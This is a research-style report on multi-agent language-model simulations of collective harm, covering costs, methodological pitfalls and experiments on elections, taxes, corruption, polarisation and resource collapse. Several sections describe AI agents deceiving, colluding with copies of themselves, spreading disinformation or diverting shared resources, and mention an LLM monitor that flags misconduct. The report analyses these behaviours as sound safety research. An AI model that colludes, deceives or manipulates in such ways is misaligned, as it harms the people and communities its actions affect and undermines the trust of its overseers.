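| Roles in a village | 30 | 20 minutes | 3,600–7,200 |
| Long-term relationships | 50 | 4 hours | 72,000–144,000 |
| Memes and religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 450,000–900,000 |

These figures assume that agents set goals at the same pace in all three experiments, although Altera reported the pace only for the first. The estimate for 500 agents is the least certain because PIANO activates its social modules only when they are useful, and 300 of those agents lived outside the towns. If only the 200 townspeople set goals this often, the range would be 180,000 to 360,000.

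The true totals are probably much higher. The count covers only goal-setting, while the agents had ten modules and also had to make decisions and talk. Some modules, such as the reflexes, add very little, but if the controller and the speech module each called a language model as often as agents set goals, the totals would triple.

Analyzing the results adds more calls. To identify agents' roles, Altera had GPT-4o read rolling sets of five goals. If the set moves forward one goal at a time, an agent with 120 goals needs 116 readings, which almost doubles the lower bound on calls for that experiment. Surveys in AgentSociety can also add many calls. Asking 30,000 agents ten questions would take 300,000 calls if each answer needs its own, the same number as ten rounds of ordinary simulated life.

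Comparing the frameworks by simulated day can mislead, because a day in Minecraft lasts only 20 minutes. A Project Sid agent therefore makes at least 120 to 240 calls per game day, somewhat fewer than the 288 of an AgentSociety agent, but at least 8,640 to 17,280 over 24 hours of real time, or 72 game days. A better comparison uses the number of decisions that matter for the harm. An agent that visits a food store once a day doesn't need a new goal every ten seconds, but an agent in a stampede might.

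### From calls to money

Researchers can calculate the cost of model calls by multiplying the input and output tokens by their separate prices and adding the results. Prices change often and differ widely between models, so the following example uses hypothetical round prices of 1 dollar per million input tokens and 4 dollars per million output tokens. Each call is assumed to use 348 input and 62 output tokens, as in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

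| One run | Calls | Cost at the example price |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia, 30 agents, 10 rounds, full formula | 11,400 | $7 |
| Concordia, 1,000 agents, 10 rounds, witnesses share one text | 90,000 | $54 |
| Concordia, 1,000 agents, 10 rounds, full formula | 10.1 million | $6,000 |
| AgentSociety, 30,000 agents, one day | 8.6 million | $5,100 |
| Project Sid, 500 agents, 2.5 hours, goals only | 450,000–900,000 | $270–$540 |

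Under the full formula, ten rounds with 1,000 agents in Concordia cost more than a day with 30,000 agents in AgentSociety. The figures for Concordia and Project Sid are probably too low, because a prompt that contains several component texts or a summary of an agent's social life is likely to exceed 348 tokens.

Newer models can also cost much more to run than you would estimate from the short answers in these tests, because many write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers typically charge for it as output. If each call in the AgentSociety example produced 1,000 additional tokens of reasoning, the day's cost would rise from about $5,100 to $39,500. Turning the reasoning off avoids most of that cost, but companies may well deploy agents with it on, and an agent that thinks ahead could treat the food store quite differently.

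### What cheaper agents can erase

Some ways to reduce computation hardly affect agents' behaviour. If many prompts begin with exactly the same text, such as the rules of the food store, a model server can process that text once and reuse the result up to the point where the prompts first differ. In the 2023 version of Concordia, an agent joins its component texts in the order the designer supplied them, so the designer can easily put the rules before Alice's name and memories. The main risk is that reordering a prompt can itself change the answer.

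A small model costs less per token and may run on the researcher's own computer. UNU's tool lets users choose separate models for the Game Master and the agents. If code already tracks the stock, a cheap model may be good enough for the Game Master to describe who saw what, and the researcher can spend the savings on the agents' decisions. Using a small model for the agents is riskier. Altera's agents collected many items only with GPT-4o, so a population running on an older model would have had less to hoard, trade or steal. A harm that requires planning or skilled deception may not appear, and the researcher could mistake the model's weakness for good behaviour.

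If 30,000 agents fall into 300 types of 100 members each, a researcher can cut the calls by 99 per cent by asking the model once per type and applying the answer to every member. This removes the differences within each type and makes its members all act the same way. Suppose each of the thirty agents at the food store decides once, with a probability of one half, to take a second portion throughout the run. The store is doomed if at least 21 do so.

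| How the agents decide | Chance of at least 21 hoarders |
|---|---|
| Thirty separate decisions | 2% |
| Five groups of six, one decision each | 19% |
| One decision for all thirty | 50% |

The average agent is equally greedy in all three cases, so checking average behaviour would not reveal the problem. But acting in unison isn't always an error, because thirty copies of one commercial assistant with the same instructions may make the same choice. Treating their decisions as independent would then make the population look too safe. The researcher has to measure how similar the deployed agents' decisions are before sharing answers among agents.

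**Trained substitutes.** A researcher can record a few thousand of the language model's decisions, train a small, fast model to imitate them, and use it for most of the population. The small model will imitate common decisions better than rare ones. Suppose an agent sabotages the food store in one decision out of 10,000. A training set of 5,000 decisions has a 61 per cent chance of containing no sabotage, yet in a simulated day with 30,000 agents and 288 rounds, the original model would sabotage the store about 860 times. The training decisions may also come only from periods when the store was well stocked, which would leave the small model's behaviour in a shortage untested. Adding decisions from deliberately created shortages would help with this second problem but wouldn't reliably capture rare actions.

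A simulation with only a sample of the population can estimate the average behaviour of the full simulation quite well if the agents don't affect each other, but collective harm depends on them doing so. In the threshold model of panic described earlier, each agent needs to see one more hoarder than the agent before it needs, and all thirty end up hoarding. If the researcher leaves out only the second agent, only the first hoards, because all the others need to see at least two hoarders.

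Suppose the researcher picks fifteen of the thirty agents at random and halves the store. It then takes at least eleven hoarders to ruin the store, and the sample produces that many only if it includes the eleven most easily alarmed agents. The chance of this is about one in 40,000, even though the full population panics every time. Samples would reproduce the panic more often if agents reacted to the share of hoarders instead of their number, but half of all samples would still lack the agent that starts it.

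Vezhnevets and colleagues propose representing a bank as a single agent, because they expect that letting a banking system emerge from individual agents' trades would take too much computing. An agent that stands for a bank with 200 employees needs a handful of model calls instead of hundreds. The simulation can still show a run on the bank by its customers, but it cannot show a failure that spreads inside the bank, for example when each department relies on another to check a risky loan.

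A researcher can test any of these shortcuts at a size small enough to run the full version too. Thirty full agents and thirty simplified ones can face the same store, once when it is full and once when it is nearly empty. The comparison should include the average number of portions taken, how often many agents hoard in the same round, and which unusual actions occur in only one version. Even so, thirty agents make only 300 decisions over ten rounds, so an action that occurs once in 10,000 decisions would appear in only about 3 per cent of such runs.

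## Harm experiments with up to fifty agents

A simulation with a few dozen agents costs little enough to repeat and is small enough for a person to read everything the agents said. Researchers have used such simulations to study failed cooperation, election propaganda, corruption and the rewriting of a tax law. How much they can learn about collective harm from the results depends on how much of the behaviour they wrote into the prompts, and on whether testing one agent would have exposed the same problem.

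### The Concordia contest

In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest to build Concordia agents that cooperate well with strangers. It attracted 197 people, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The agents played five games, described by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*:

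- Pub coordination: friends try to end up in the same pub, although they have different favourites and a pub may unexpectedly close.
- Haggling: two to four merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
- Labour action: workers decide each day whether to strike. A strike raises everyone's wages if enough workers join, but those who keep working get paid in the meantime.
- State formation: the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers happy.
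- Reality show: contestants talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The organisers scripted the rules, the characters' life stories and some of the other players, such as stubborn negotiators and naive altruists. Contestants wrote the code that prepared the model's prompts. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could call it only a limited number of times per step. Within these limits, the agents chose what to say and do.

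The games mixed players in two ways. In a "resident" scenario, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority, which tested whether they cooperated with each other and withstood a few selfish newcomers. In a "visitor" scenario, the submitted agent joined a majority of the organisers' players and had to work out their customs. Concordia suits this kind of test because it separates the agents from the Game Master, so the organisers could swap players without rewriting the game.

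A language model scored each agent on the outcomes that the Game Master had produced. The games had different scales, so Smith and colleagues converted the results to numbers between 0 and 1:

normalised score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in that scenario. In the final evaluation, which used 14 scenarios the contestants had not seen, the average was 0.426. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of several skills a scenario required, including persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

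In the logs, agents lost track of the task, made selfish choices or drifted from their goals. Contestants also struggled with agents that said one thing and did another. Abby's empty promise of a pickaxe came from the same fault, which can therefore arise without PIANO's parallel modules. A test of one agent with scripted partners would reveal most of these weaknesses.

Suppose, by contrast, that a strike needs three of five workers to succeed and only one has walked out. A second worker who joins loses a day's pay for nothing, so staying at work is sensible for each of the other four, and all five end up with low wages. The contest included this problem, but its scores don't distinguish such failures from incompetence.

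The clearest evidence of interaction came from the final round, in which the five best submissions and the baseline played each other. The agent MegaMind entered with the highest Elo rating, a measure based on wins and losses. In the final its Elo rating was the lowest, below the baseline's, although three other ranking methods put it fourth of six. The winner, which looked for common ground with the other players while considering its own profit, had entered in fourth place. An agent's results against one population are therefore a poor guide to its results against another.

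Smith and colleagues caution that many agents may have been overfitted to the practice scenarios, and that the model sometimes produced no meaningful output. Gemma 2 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the average of 0.426 is weak evidence of how well current agents cooperate.

### Elections with a propagandist

The small-town election that Vezhnevets and colleagues supplied with Concordia in 2023 has five agents. Alice and Bob run for mayor of Riverbend, Charlie aims to ruin Alice's reputation with disinformation, and the other two only vote. The example illustrated the software and had no measured results, and its electorate is too small to measure much. If everyone votes, with each candidate choosing themselves and Charlie choosing Bob, Alice needs both remaining votes to win, even if nobody believes Charlie.

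*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* describes a larger election in the fictional town of Storhampton. Its agents use Mastodon, a real social media platform, on a server connected to Concordia. The candidates are Bill, who promises tax breaks for local industry, and Bradley, who promises environmental regulation and social programmes. The simulation covers one day in 48 half-hour steps, and at each step the agents answer a survey on how they would vote. The developers ran three versions on GPT-4o-mini, each with both 20 and 100 agents.

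| Version | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Bradley's early lead disappears during the day | Much the same |
| Voters care only about a stable job | Bill leads from the start | Much the same |
| One voter, Glenn, spreads disinformation for Bill | Bradley's lead is mostly gone after five steps | Much like the control |

The researchers scripted the policies, the voters' personalities and Glenn's goal, while the agents chose what to post, whom to follow and how to vote. Bill's lead in the second version is hardly a collective effect, because the prompt gave every voter a reason to prefer him, and surveying a single voter would have shown that preference.

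Glenn is a faulty agent among sound ones, so a tester could spot him from his first few posts. Measuring his effect on the others requires a population, but that effect seems limited. The control run in effect replaced Glenn with an ordinary voter, and Bradley lost his lead there too. At most, Glenn made Bradley lose it sooner, and with only one run per version, even that difference could be due to chance.

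In the control, voters questioned at the start preferred Bradley, perhaps because language models tend to lean left, and the developers suggest that social interaction later overrode this bias. If so, a test of isolated agents would have predicted the wrong election result. To confirm that interaction caused the change, the researchers would need another control in which the same agents answer the same 48 surveys without reading each other's posts, since repeated questioning alone might change their answers.

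The developers attribute Glenn's small effect among 100 agents to dilution and suggest that the number of malicious agents has to grow with the population. Their rule for building the network helps explain this. A voter follows any other voter with a probability of about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.32, whatever the size of the town, so Glenn starts with about a third of the voters as followers in either town. But each of Glenn's followers follows about eight accounts in the small town, including the two candidates, and about 34 in the large one. Glenn visits the platform somewhat more often than the others, roughly 17 times a day against their 12, but this can't make up for four times as many competing accounts.

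In 2026, *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* reused the Storhampton election to study engagement, and added three news feeds, one slanted towards each candidate and one neutral. A researcher could use feeds like these to compare a biased news source that reaches many voters with a single propagandist like Glenn.

### Governments run by agents

Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, used Concordia to compare forms of government. Six agents trade wood, stone and iron and use them to build houses. Three are skilled builders and three are novices, who can buy houses or pay to learn the skill. The Game Master sets their taxes and aims for either equality or productivity. The governments differ in who decides which materials the tax money goes towards:

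- Under the "Full-Libertarian" system, each agent directs its own taxes.
- Under the "Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian" system, the agents vote and the Game Master carries out the result.
- Under the "Full-Utilitarian" system, the Game Master decides alone.

When the Game Master aimed for equality, the agents seemed to build slightly more houses and trade more building skill under the Full-Utilitarian system. When it aimed for productivity, all three activities seemed highest under the Full-Libertarian system. Dizaji also built a similar world with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In that world, the ratio of houses built to houses traded was highest under the voting system, so the two methods gave partly different results.

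A custom component made the experiment possible by tracking inventories, skills, houses, votes and taxes for the Game Master. But Dizaji ran each of the six combinations of government and goal only once, so the differences between governments could be due to chance. One of the final summaries also contained a hallucination. The Game Master's language model both set the taxes and determined what happened to the taxpayers, so a difference between governments could come from its rulings rather than from the agents' incentives. The main measure was economic activity, so the results show no clear harm that a test of one agent could have missed.

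*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) deals with harm more directly. Its Concordia agents play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament, each with its own objectives and powers, under a communist, socialist or federal system. The researchers kept the Game Master strictly reactive, so it passes on messages and resolves actions but doesn't introduce opportunities for corruption or favour any outcome.

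A separate language model reads fixed-length pieces of the transcripts and flags misconduct. On 200 pieces it agreed substantially with human annotators, though it flagged misconduct slightly less often. The number of flagged pieces measures how much misconduct occurs, but not whether it is collective. A test of the treasury alone would probably reveal whether it diverts money on its own, but the test has to include the parliament too if the parliament agrees to ignore the diversion in return for a share.

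Other Concordia studies restrict the agents more because they are about individual psychology. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) divides each simulation into scenes with a fixed place, cast and set of events, but lets the agents speak freely within them. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), the agents pick their actions from multiple-choice lists. Both techniques would make a harm experiment easier to repeat, though a fixed list, like a fully coded world, rules out any action the researchers did not include.

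### Collusion and resource collapse

Some entries in the Concordia contest attempted rudimentary collusion. One agent, Secret AIgent, tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Another, Sherlock, looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. A third repeated its opponents' statements with small alterations to confuse their reasoning. Human designers chose these strategies, so they are not evidence that agents collude spontaneously. Secret AIgent finished only 20th and Sherlock 23rd of 26 in the main ranking. But recognising copies could support a price cartel if many sellers used the same agent.

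*Colosseum* (2026), which studies collusion in a different framework called Terrarium, separates what a prompt tells agents to do from what they do. Agents may collude without any instruction, or they may follow an instruction to collude and achieve nothing, which the paper calls "collusion-on-paper". It therefore measures how far the result departs from the group's shared objective as well as judging what the agents say. A Concordia study could do the same by comparing the transcripts with a grounded variable such as prices, and not counting talk of collusion as harm if prices stayed the same.

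The best-known experiments on resource collapse also took place outside Concordia. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes GovSim, a 2024 simulator in which agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Only a small fraction of the language models sustained the resource, and most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. In related games, Willis and colleagues (2025) made agents explicitly consider future consequences, and the resource lasted longer. In Concordia, an experimenter could add this step to an agent as one more component.

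If poor foresight is the main cause, testing one agent can give an early warning. A tester could ask it what would happen if all thirty agents took two portions a round from the food store for ten rounds, since watching a single agent at the store reveals nothing. A wrong answer would be a bad sign, but an agent that answers correctly might still take too much because it expects its neighbours to hoard.

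All GovSim agents have equal rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a simulator in which one agent, the ruler, has the formal right to seize everything left in the shared pool. Earlier simulations had not covered this case. Concordia supports such unequal roles. A ruler could empty the food store in a single round, and testing the ruler alone might well reveal that danger. The collective part of the problem is whether the other agents resist, submit or start hoarding before the ruler takes what is left.

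### Project Sid's tax vote

The tax experiment in *Project Sid* had 29 agents: 25 voters, three influencers and an election manager. The voters had different occupations and could talk to anyone and do anything the game allowed. The original law was the 20 per cent tax described earlier. Altera left out police to keep the experiment simpler, but the agent working as a guard often chose to watch over the community chests.

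Each run lasted 20 minutes:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Five tax collections, all under the original law |
| 5 | Voters and influencers comment on the constitution |
| 6 | The election manager turns the comments into amendments |
| 7 | The 25 voters answer yes, no or abstain on each amendment |
| 8 | Language models list the amendments that passed and rewrite the constitution |
| 10 | All agents receive the new constitution |
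| 10–20 | Five more tax collections |

Altera scripted the influencers' opinions in detail. An anti-tax influencer's prompt described a 20 per cent tax as "incredibly high" and proposed 5 to 10 per cent, while a pro-tax influencer wanted at least 25 per cent. Altera also fixed the schedule and the original law. The agents chose their own conversations, comments and votes, and how much tax they paid.

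Before the vote, the voters paid about 20 per cent on average, whichever side the influencers were on. In the anti-tax run that Altera presents in detail, the new constitution lowered the rate to 5 to 10 per cent, and average payments fell to 9 per cent. Payments rose when the influencers were pro-tax.

Two control conditions tested how this happened. In one, the agents commented and voted as before, but the constitution stayed the same whatever the result. In the other, the constitution could change, but the agents lacked their social, goal and grounding modules. Altera ran each of the three conditions four times with anti-tax influencers and four times with pro-tax ones, for 24 runs in all.

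| Condition | Payments with anti-tax influencers | Payments with pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full agents, law can change | Fall | Rise |
| Full agents, frozen law | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Reduced agents, law can change | Rise | Rise |

The frozen constitution is the most informative control. The influencers kept talking, but the voters didn't start evading the tax, so the influencers' effect on payments came through changes to the law. The result for the agents with fewer modules is harder to interpret. Altera concludes that influence needs the missing modules, but it removed several at once, and it is unclear why payments rose even with anti-tax influencers.

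A test of one agent would not have shown the drop in payments, which appears only after many influenced voters have changed the law for everyone. A voter observed alone would have paid its 20 per cent, and the frozen-law runs suggest that it would have kept paying after talking to an influencer. A tester who also asked how it would vote might have noticed a change of opinion.

### Capture or ordinary persuasion?

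A small group captures a rule-making process when it uses the process to benefit itself at the expense of the people the process should serve. Parts of the tax experiment resemble capture. Three agents without a vote changed the law for 25 others, and in the anti-tax run the new legal rate fell within the range in the influencer's prompt.

The influencers could also get a proposal onto the ballot without convincing anyone, because they submitted 3 of the 28 comments and the election manager had instructions to draft amendments that reflected all opinions. Voters could only accept or reject the manager's drafts, so this gave the influencers some control over the agenda.

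On the other hand, the influencers argued openly and voters decided. The influencer prompts in *Project Sid* contain no instruction to lie, threaten or bribe. Voters may also have preferred a lower rate without being manipulated, because the tax was severe. One builder began with 60 items. If it gathered nothing more, five collections at 20 per cent would leave it with about 20 items (60 × 0.8⁵), while five at 9 per cent would leave about 37.

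The pro-tax runs are stronger evidence of influence because the voters accepted higher taxes. But Altera measured only what went into the chests, not what the village gained or lost from it, so neither pro-tax nor anti-tax influence was clearly harmful. The experiment is best described as ordinary persuasion in a process that a determined group could probably take control of.

The wording of the prompts was another weakness. The request for comments included the question "What should change?", which implies that something should. The voting prompt included an instruction to look at the proposals and "vote for them", which a language model could take to mean approving them. This may have made amendments of any kind more likely to pass. The wording cannot explain why the law moved in opposite directions under different influencers, but it could make the voters seem easier to sway than they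 were. After the vote, one language model listed the successful amendments and another rewrote the law, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the new constitution against the votes.

Every run had influencers on one side or the other, so the results don't show what the voters would have done without them. A follow-up could include runs without influencers, runs in which they may talk but not comment, and runs in which they may comment but not talk. If comments alone were enough to change the law, the influencers' power would come from setting the agenda rather than from persuading voters. To test for capture, the chests should also supply something that all the voters need, such as food, while the influencers have their own supply. If the voters then abolished the tax and went hungry, it would be clear that they had been harmed.

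### What small populations rule out

Some harms need only a few agents. A cartel may have three members and a negotiation two sides, and committees and some markets are also small, so an experiment with a handful of agents can match the real situation in size. Size becomes a problem when researchers use such a small group to represent a much larger population, such as a city.

In a population of 20, the smallest share a malicious agent can have is 5 per cent. To study one propagandist per thousand voters, a researcher needs at least a thousand agents. In Storhampton, Glenn's apparent effect disappeared when his share of the population fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, which suggests that the share matters.

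Chance also has more influence in small groups. If 20 voters each tossed a coin, a candidate's vote share would typically land about 11 percentage points from an even split, compared with 5 points for 100 voters. If a candidate's lead disappears among 20 agents, the change may therefore be due to chance.

Researchers can't use a single village to study how harm spreads between communities or stays within one. The agents in Altera's role experiment all lived in one place, and the company needed 500 agents to follow a religion's spread from town to town.

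Finally, small populations exaggerate personal contact. The tax experiment had three influencers and 25 voters. If the influencers had divided the voters among themselves, each could have spent about 50 seconds with every voter in their share during the seven minutes before the ballot. With 2,500 voters, they would have had half a second per voter and would have needed supporters to pass the message on. An experiment with 25 voters doesn't test whether the message would survive being passed on.

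## Harm experiments with hundreds to thousands of agents

AgentSociety and Project Sid can both run larger populations than the experiments above used, but the published studies are smaller than the headline figures suggest. AgentSociety's 10,000 agents come from tests of the simulator. For the social experiments themselves, Piao and colleagues give much lower numbers:

| Experiment | Agents | What the researchers varied |
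|---|---|---|
| Polarisation over gun control | 100 | Opinions that agents encountered |
| Inflammatory messages | 100 | Tone of the messages, blocking of users or connections |
| Universal basic income | 100 | $1,000 a month or nothing |
| Hurricane | 1,000 | Weather |
| Low-carbon travel (added in 2026) | 200 | Six competing campaigns |

The number of agents in the inflammatory-messages experiment comes from an overview diagram, while the main text gives "hundreds of agents". Concordia's Storhampton election, with up to 100 agents, was about as large as most of these experiments.

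### Polarisation

Piao and colleagues had agents discuss gun control under three conditions. When agents talked freely, 39 per cent ended up with more extreme opinions and 33 per cent with more moderate ones. When they received only persuasive messages supporting their own view, 52 per cent became more extreme. When they received only opposing messages, 89 per cent became more moderate and the other 11 per cent changed sides.

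The free-discussion result is not evidence that talking polarises agents. If 72 agents change their opinions and each is equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 33 occurs more than half the time. The rise from 39 to 52 per cent, which Piao and colleagues interpret as an echo chamber, is also uncertain. Even if the 100 agents in each run were independent, the margin of error on this 13-point difference would be about 14 points, and agents who talk to each other are not independent. Piao and colleagues report no repeat runs. The effect of opposing messages is much too large to dismiss as chance.

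The size of the population probably mattered little. Researchers could send a single agent a series of agreeable messages, see whether its opinion becomes more extreme, and repeat the test with opposing messages. The experiment with 100 agents may have been little more than this test run 100 times. A population is necessary if agents with extreme opinions write harsher messages that make others more extreme, or if agents choose like-minded contacts. Researchers could check for such effects by giving one group messages written in advance and letting another group write its own. If opinions became more extreme only in the second group, interaction would be the cause.

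### Inflammatory messages

The experiment on inflammatory messages used the real case of a woman found in chains in the Chinese city of Xuzhou. The researchers planted neutral messages with selected agents in the control run, and emotional, one-sided messages in a second run. Two further runs added countermeasures, with a language model judging whether each message was inflammatory. One suspended accounts that repeatedly shared inflammatory messages, and the other permanently cut the connection between sender and receiver.

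Over about 30 time steps, the inflammatory messages reached far more agents than the neutral ones and provoked stronger emotions. Both countermeasures helped, and suspending accounts worked better than cutting connections. Piao and colleagues conclude that targeting users may work better for platforms than changing the network.

However, the two countermeasures were not equally severe. Suppose an agent with 20 contacts sends inflammatory messages to three of them. Cutting those connections leaves it with 17 contacts, while suspending the agent removes all 20. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of connections under both countermeasures and count the harmless messages each one blocked.

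It is also unclear how much of the spread was harmful. In interviews, agents said they shared messages out of sympathy, worry and a sense of duty to inform others, and because they wanted institutions to respond. Some of this alarm is justified in a case of real abuse. The experiment measured reach and emotion but not whether agents came to believe something false, so a rule that blocked accurate warnings could have scored well.

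Population size matters more here than in the polarisation experiment. Suppose each agent that receives a message passes it on to an average of 0.8 new agents. The message reaches about 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents for each one that started with it, and then dies out. If five agents start with the message, it reaches about 25, which is a quarter of a population of 100 but 0.25 per cent of a population of 10,000. In the smaller population, a message that is dying out can look like one that is spreading widely.

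A larger population can also include a few accounts with very large audiences. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a separate misinformation simulation in which blocking selected influencers worked well, especially in networks where a few accounts have most of the connections. Public accuracy labels also worked, but encouraging comments made no significant difference. With 100 agents, no account can have more than 99 followers, so the benefit of blocking a major influencer is hard to measure.

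### Do the results match real experiments?

Piao and colleagues write that AgentSociety reproduced behaviours and outcomes from five real-world social experiments, but the evidence varies widely. They do not compare the polarisation percentages with any human data, and for inflammatory messages they cite only the general finding that such content spreads differently from ordinary news.

**Basic income.** Two simulations used agents modelled on residents of Texas. In one, every agent began to receive $1,000 a month at step 96. Over the next 24 steps, these agents spent more and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire. Piao and colleagues consider the simulation validated because a real trial in Texas had similar effects, but they compare only the direction of the changes.

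The higher spending is unsurprising, since the agents have more money and a formula turns their inclination to spend into a budget. The lower depression scores could reflect text about money and well-being in the language model's training data. A tester could check this by giving the questionnaire to one agent with the payment and one without. Studying effects on prices and wages requires a population, and those effects depend on how many people receive the money. The simulation paid everyone, whereas a trial that pays a small part of a city's population barely affects the city's prices.

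The hurricane experiment has the best evidence, because Piao and colleagues compared the simulation with recorded movements. They gave 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina, weather updates for 28 August to 5 September 2019, around the time of Hurricane Dorian. Before the storm, 70 to 90 per cent of the agents travelled each day. The share fell to about 30 per cent and then recovered. The simulated curve of daily trips resembled the real one, but differed somewhat at the peak of the storm.

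The comparison covers only nine days and uses normalised curves, so it tests the timing and shape of the dip but not the actual number of trips. The period labelled "landfall" runs from 31 August to 2 September, but Dorian was still near the Bahamas then and passed the South Carolina coast around 5 September. Those three days were also the Labor Day weekend, so the holiday may have caused part of the recorded dip. Researchers could check this by comparing the same weekend in another year.

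Using 1,000 agents in the hurricane experiment made the estimates more precise and allowed a map of activity by neighbourhood. When 30 per cent of agents travel, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 agents and 9 with 100. But an agent that reads a hurricane warning can decide to stay at home without reacting to anyone else. Adding blocked roads or crowded shelters would have tested how agents affect one another.

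**Low-carbon travel.** Six research teams had one simulated day to persuade 200 agents in Beijing to travel in less polluting ways, using conversations, posters and public announcements. The next day, the agents expressed greener attitudes and caused lower emissions under all six campaigns. Appeals to personal moral duty generally worked better than telling agents what others expected of them. This agrees with earlier research on people, but it may also mean the agents are easy to persuade. A campaign for something harmful would be a useful comparison.

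Li and Tao warn that weak validation can lead people to treat a simulator as a causal model when researchers have only shown that it produces plausible text. AgentSociety's experiments, except the one on the hurricane, are open to this objection. They are better evidence of how the agents respond to messages and money than of how people do.

### Tracing a collective outcome to its causes

*CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reused AgentSociety's polarisation and inflammatory-message scenarios to find out which changes would affect the outcome. Five language-model agents outside the simulation propose measurable factors, such as ratios or network properties, and discard those that don't improve predictions of the outcome. Where the direction of causation remains unclear, they run pairs of simulations that differ in one factor and check whether the outcome changes consistently.

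CAMO ranks possible interventions by their expected effect. In both AgentSociety scenarios, 60 per cent of its top five interventions were effective, averaged over three runs. The best competing methods reached 50 per cent for polarisation and 26 per cent for inflammatory messages. CAMO could help a researcher who has seen harmful behaviour in a population of agents but doesn't know what caused it. Yu and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator, and the method can miss causes that the simulation doesn't log.

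AgentSociety 2 could support similar studies, but its ready-made games are small. Its documented examples include a two-agent game and a public goods game in which four agents decide over several rounds how much to contribute to a common pot. A researcher who wants a thousand contributors has to design the larger experiment.

### Project Sid's six towns and twenty priests

The large-scale results in *Project Sid* come from one 9,000-second run with 500 agents. About 200 agents started in six towns and 300 in the surrounding countryside, and agents often moved between towns. A language model generated their personalities at random, except for those of 20 priests in Meadowbrook, one of the towns. The priests' prompts gave them a strong desire to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion.

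Altera counted conversions by keywords. An agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Both groups were still growing after two hours. The area in which other agents could hear a convert also grew as priests and converts travelled.

These keywords are a poor measure of belief. An agent that said "I don't believe in the Spaghetti Monster" would count as a direct convert, as would one that repeated a priest's words out of politeness. Agents could also move from unconverted to indirect and then direct convert, but never back, so the total could not fall even if every convert lost interest.

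Such a count of converts can rise without any religion spreading. If each of the 480 other agents had a 0.1 per cent chance per minute of using one of the four keywords for an unrelated reason, about 14 per cent of them, or 67 agents, would count as converts after 150 minutes. A run without priests would have measured this effect, but Altera did not report one.

It is unlikely that many Minecraft villagers would start talking about Pastafarianism on their own, and Altera traced which agents had heard a keyword before they used one themselves. This makes the run fairly good evidence that the priests' vocabulary spread, but it is weak evidence that other agents adopted the priests' beliefs.

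The run also doesn't show how much of the spread depended on converts passing the message on. The 20 priests could in principle have spoken to everybody themselves, since dividing up the other agents would have left each priest 24 to reach, or about one every six minutes. A researcher could measure spread through the population by counting the converts who had heard the message only from other converts, and by removing the priests halfway through to see whether the message kept spreading.

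Altera also tracked memes, which it defined as recurring themes such as "eco" or "dance". Agents in Woodhaven often discussed environmental themes, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. The towns produced more memes per agent than the countryside, and Altera concludes that memes need a certain minimum population density. But by Altera's dimensions, the towns were about 16 times as densely populated as the countryside at the start, so the comparison can't show whether there is such a minimum or whether memes increase gradually with density.

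The differences between towns may come from agents copying their neighbours, but with only 33 agents per town, one town may have started with more pranksters. A researcher could test this by moving the same agents to different towns and rerunning the simulation. If pranks stayed popular in Clearwater whoever lived there, the agents' personalities could not be the cause.

In a study of harm, the number of separate communities may matter more than the total population. With six towns, a researcher can see whether a harmful idea stays local and can introduce a countermeasure in three of them. But agents carry ideas from town to town, so the towns do not replace repeat runs.

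### Agreement from interaction or from a shared model

If all agents run on the same language model, a thousand of them can agree without having influenced each other. Suppose agents estimate a quantity and each is wrong by about 20 points in a random direction. The average of 1,000 agents will be wrong by about 0.6 points. But if the model makes every agent's estimate 20 points too low, the average will also be 20 points too low, however many agents there are. A larger population makes this error harder to notice, because the average varies less and so looks more reliable.

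Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes a test. Agents rate a statement from 0 to 100 and discuss it, and the researcher repeats the discussion with different starting opinions. If the agents average each other's views, the final average depends on where the group started. If the model imposes its own view, the group ends up in the same place each time. In Yang's formula,

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

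where p is the opinion that the model gives on its own and κ measures how strongly it pulls the group there. At κ = 0 the agents only average their opinions, and at κ = 1 their starting opinions make no difference.

Suppose, for example, that agents discuss how likely the food store is to run out, the model's own estimate is 30 per cent, and κ is 0.5. A group that starts at 80 per cent ends at 55, and one that starts at 20 ends at 25, so the difference between the groups halves from 60 points to 30. A researcher who ran only the first group might conclude that discussion had calmed the agents, although the model's own estimate accounts for the whole change.

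Yang applied the test to several models from 2026. On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, the groups mostly averaged their opinions. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points below their starting average, while groups with Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly moved. To rule out an effect of the scale's lower limit, Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water. Groups with Qwen3.7-Max reached the correct figure of about 71 whether they started far below or above it.

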